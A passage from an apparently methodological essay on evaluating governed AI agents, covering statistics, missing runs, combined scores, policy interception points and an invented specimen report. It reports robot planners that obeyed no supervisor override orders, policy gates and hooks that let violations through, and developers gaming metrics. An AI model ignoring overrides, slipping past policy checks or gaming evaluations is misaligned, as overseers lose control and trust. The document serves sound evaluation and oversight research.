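The effect of a real gate also varied with the type of task. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls. In paired comparisons with an ungoverned agent, its gate raised success on a set of 30 airline tasks. Success on retail tasks was slightly lower with the gate, but none of the differences were significant.

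#### Making several comparisons

Comparing every pair of four variants takes six tests. If none of the variants differed, six independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one false positive 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶).

Holm's correction controls this risk. The evaluators sort the six p-values and compare the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The 17-point gain, with a p-value of about 0.02, is significant if the evaluators planned only one comparison, but not if that p-value is the smallest of six, because the threshold is then 0.0083. Evaluators should name the main comparison before the runs and count every other comparison they make, including those for separate categories and measures.

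*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) compared configurations of a small coding agent on 30 tasks, then tested the apparent leaders on 40 more. Neither lead recurred on the new tasks, where the scores were 20 against 19 and 22 against 21. The leading configurations had changed between the two rounds, so chance may not be the only reason. Over all 70 tasks, the largest difference between a configuration and one of the baselines was 10 tasks that only the configuration solved against 3 that only the baseline solved. The p-value was 0.09 even before correcting for five comparisons.

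A full ranking is rarely justified when there are more configurations. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) found that only 17 of 45 pairs differed significantly after correction, and most of those paired a strong configuration with a weak one.

### When the variants have different valid runs

Suppose two variants each succeed in 90% of runs on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones, with 100 runs of each kind. Both should score 60%. If a machine failure deletes the results of half of one variant's hard runs, its score rises to 105 out of 150, or 70%, although the agent performed no better.

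Zhang and colleagues avoid this by comparing only the cases where every system has a valid result. They planned 792 combinations of task and model for each scaffold, and 691 were valid for all six scaffolds. EvoX, their own scaffold, came first with 56.2%, but it led the second-placed scaffold by about two combinations.

Matching makes the comparison fairer, but the success rate then covers only the matched runs. In the example above, both variants would score 70% on those runs, which overstates how well either does on the full test set. A report should give the matched difference and each variant's success rate over all its valid runs. It can also give the lowest and highest possible rates by counting the missing runs first as failures and then as successes. For the damaged variant, these are 52.5% and 77.5%.

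*mini-psych-agent* (2026) also kept only the seeds that had complete results under all five configurations. That left too few seeds to estimate 4 of its 228 planned comparisons, but it still corrected for multiple comparisons across all 228. It warns that this correction can't account for earlier selection of tasks or results, and that its conclusions apply only to the runs it kept.

If the policy layer crashes under a normal load, the run is still valid and the crash counts against the governed variant, because the policy layer is part of the tested system.

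### What a combined score can hide

A single score makes variants easy to rank, but good results on one measure can offset a serious failure on another. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested four robot-control systems in 125 simulated household scenarios. Its combined score averages four parts, which cover permissions, recovery, software upgrades and accountability. In 25 of the scenarios, a supervisor tried to stop the robot or change its task.

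| System | Combined score | Override orders obeyed | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with governance checks | 0.94 | 100% | 70% |
| Planner that picks feasible actions | 0.72 | 0% | 90% |
| Planner that writes its own code | 0.64 | 40% | 88% |
| Planner that pursues only the task | 0.58 | 0% | 90% |

The second-placed system obeyed no override orders, yet it scored higher than one that obeyed 40% of them. The ranking was the same under all three sets of weights that Qin and colleagues tried, so changing the weights did not expose the problem.

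Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would barely lower the score of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

Ye and colleagues instead multiply each attempt's score by a safety score, so a serious violation can cancel the credit for finishing the task. But averaging over many attempts can still hide the violation. If 99 attempts score 0.80 and one scores zero because of a violation, the average is 0.79.

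A safer method is to set limits first, such as no out-of-scope effects in the test set, and compare only the variants that meet them. Few test sets are large enough to rule out rare failures, so a variant that meets the limits may still be unsafe.

### Systems that should not share a ranking

Some systems differ too much to be compared fairly on total scores alone. Qin and colleagues group systems by what they support, from basic permission checks on one robot to oversight of a whole fleet. They recommend comparing systems within the same group, comparing them on one dimension at a time, or following one system as it develops.

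If a system lacks a feature that a test needs, the report should mark the test as unsupported, not as a pass or a failure. In the benchmark's own results, however, two systems that could not detect an override scored a perfect 1.0 for "override integrity".

Suppose the support agent cannot issue refunds but a rival product can. If the test has no refund tasks, the rival cannot break a refund rule, so equal contract-failure rates would not show that the two are equally safe. Readers can still use the reports to compare how both agents look up parcels. But if the retailer had removed the refund permission as a control, the evaluation should give both variants the refund tasks, so that the report shows which failures the restriction prevents and what useful work it blocks.

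### One policy at four interception points

Even two reports that name the same policy file may describe different protection, because the check can sit in different places. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, sent the same requests to one policy engine by four routes: a wrapper inside the agent's program, a gateway in front of a tool server, a proxy on the network, and a hook that a coding agent calls before using a tool. With the wrapper as the baseline, the 1,540 drivable cases, meaning those the engine could evaluate, gave these results:

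| Interception point | Same outcome as the wrapper | Could not carry the case | No decision | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | 345 | 1,195 | 0 | 91.8 ms |
| Network proxy | 1,173 | 367 | 0 | 54.7 ms |
| Coding-agent hook | 347 | 1,188 | 5 | 43.9 ms |

All 1,865 comparisons in each run matched, including the verdict on every rule and the audit record. The five cases without a decision came from one defect, in which the hook never consulted the policy. Depending on the settings, the system either refused the call without recording a decision, or did not stop it and only counted a gap in the evidence. The system's original test cases missed the defect, and Shaw found it with automatically generated ones.

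Reporting only the matching comparisons would make the hook look almost perfect, even though it could not handle 1,188 cases, 77% of the total. Shaw traces 857 of those cases to how the test program drove the hook, so the 77% shows how little of the policy the test exercised there, rather than measuring a limit of the hook itself.

If the gateway does not pass a call's destination to the engine, the engine treats a rule about destinations as not applicable and allows the call. A report should therefore list which rules could take effect at the interception point tested.

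A report should also record what the policy layer received. When Shaw deliberately removed the arguments from calls on their way to the engine, 97 of the 217 affected cases could be detected only by comparing the recorded requests. Without those records, the loss in these cases would go unnoticed until a rule depended on the missing information.

Shaw built the governance system and its test suite, introduced the faults deliberately, and used synthetic requests. The study therefore shows what such a comparison can reveal, but not how consistent other systems are.

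### Objections to a common format

#### It costs too much

Four variants, three operating conditions, 40 tasks and 5 seeds make

4 × 3 × 40 × 5 = 2,400 runs

before any search for damaging disturbances. At 35,000 tokens per run, that is 84 million tokens. It is hard to say how this compares with ordinary practice. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a pilot audit, found that none of the twelve reported its costs.

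Most teams can start with much less. Two variants, nominal runs and one set of faults, with 40 tasks and 3 seeds, take 480 runs. Going from five runs per task to three reduces the effective sample only from 59 to about 55, if the within-task correlation is 0.6. A smaller minimum report could then contain:

- the configuration record, with every difference between the variants marked
- task success and contract failure for each category, with pass^3
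- the paired difference, its interval and the number of comparisons made
- containment for the most common faults, with a control arm
- policy outcomes, with a labelled sample of allowed and blocked actions
- one counterexample for each hard contract that a run broke
- invalid runs, and conditions that the evaluators did not test

The shorter report leaves out the robustness curves, so it can't show how the agent handles well-chosen disturbances. An agent that can move money or delete data probably needs the longer report.

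#### Developers will game it

Developers can tune for any published measure, for example by making the agent stop early to raise its containment rate or by dropping a contract it often breaks.

Results are also easier to game without a set format. Chu and colleagues link the lack of one to results that no one can compare and to "leaderboard hacking". A format can make gaming harder by pairing measures so that gaming one lowers the score on the other. Qin and colleagues, for example, check whether refusals were correct so that a system cannot win by refusing everything. Evaluators can also fix the contracts and faults before the runs and keep some tasks hidden from developers, although outsiders can't reproduce results on hidden tasks.

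#### It is too early to standardise

This is probably the strongest objection, since no published study shows that reports in the March 2026 format lead to better decisions. A standard form could also make a poorly run evaluation look respectable. Reuel and colleagues found that recommendations in the evaluation literature mostly concern disclosure, and much less often how to carry out a test.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests a gradual approach, in which guidelines become requirements only as the field settles on norms. It cites the TOP Guidelines on openness in research, which appeared in 2015 and had a major update in 2025. For agents, evaluators could agree now on definitions and raw counts, and leave the thresholds, weights and fault mixes open. If the preferred formula for a rate changes, as it did for outcome consistency,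 readers can recalculate the rate from the raw counts.

The basic details are also worth requiring, regardless of what is decided about the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twelve agent papers in the pilot audit averaged 0.38 for disclosure, compared with 0.66 for papers on older kinds of benchmark. The five-field scoring scheme is new and, according to the audit's conclusion, may not be the right one.

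#### The policies are too different

One retailer may forbid its agent to read home addresses while another allows it. Their contract-failure rates then measure different things, and one retailer may look worse because it has more rules.

For a future study, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes writing the same protections in each system's policy language, where the language allows it, and reporting safety and usefulness together. Evaluators could agree on a few shared contracts, such as "open only the record of the customer who wrote", and list each organisation's other contracts separately.

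Evaluators can then run the same checker on all the traces. *NOMOS* checked its recorded transcripts against a separate, hand-written set of rules. On the retail tasks, this check found 40 violations that the gate had let through. Of these, 21 fell under two clauses missing from the gate's own rules, so the gate's log could not have revealed them.

### A specimen report

Everything in this specimen is invented. It brings together the support agent's results and adds one new figure, the contract-failure rate without governance.

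| Support agent, November 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Example-LM, version 2026-09-15; support-agent 3.2; full records attached |
| Tasks | 40 tasks in four equal categories, 5 seeds each |
| Difference between variants | Policy checks only |
| Main comparison, chosen in advance | Task success under nominal conditions |

| Nominal results | No governance | Policy shield |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 120 of 200 (60%) | 154 of 200 (77%) |
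| Paired difference | | +17 points (95% interval 3 to 31) |
| pass@5 | 31 of 40 tasks | 36 of 40 tasks |
| pass^5 | 15 of 40 tasks | 24 of 40 tasks |
| Contract failures | 72 of 200 (36%) | 31 of 200 (15.5%) |
| Never terminated | 5 of 200 | 9 of 200 |
| Tokens per run | 30,000 | 38,500 |
| Tool-use successes | 45 of 50 | 43 of 50 |
| Planning successes | 35 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Policy-constrained successes | 30 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
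| Misuse successes (correct refusals) | 10 of 50 | 41 of 50 |

| Further results, policy shield only | |
|---|---|
| Faults | 200 scheduled, 170 fired, 136 detected, 119 then mitigated, 102 contained (60%) |
| Containment by fault type | Timeout 83%; missing tool 61%; partial reply 61%; wrong value 31% |
| Out-of-scope effects | 6 of 200 undisturbed runs; 9 of 170 runs with a fault |
| Policy outcomes | 1,544 actions allowed, 71 rewritten, 160 blocked, 25 escalated |
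| Policy errors | False blocks 3.5%; missed blocks 13%, possibly as high as 28% |
| Searched success at budgets 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Tool use 86%, 74%, 66%, 60%; policy-constrained 76%, 58%, 36%, 38% |
| Random success at the same budgets | Tool use 86%, 84%, 82%, 78%; policy-constrained 76%, 76%, 72%, 74% |
| Soft contracts broken | Unsupported date, 18 runs; no progress, 11 runs |
| Hard contracts broken | Wrong customer's record, 6 runs; attempted database change, 3 runs |
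| Counterexample | The agent opens the wrong record when two customers match and postcodes are missing: 9 of 10 fresh runs with the trigger, 0 of 10 without |
| Invalid runs | 3, all from a machine failure; repeated and listed separately |
| Not tested | Faults and searched perturbations without governance; limited permissions; risk-based routing; a realistic mix of emails |
| What the results support | The shield makes the agent refuse far more misuse. Its effect on ordinary enquiries is unclear, and it still lets some privacy breaches through |
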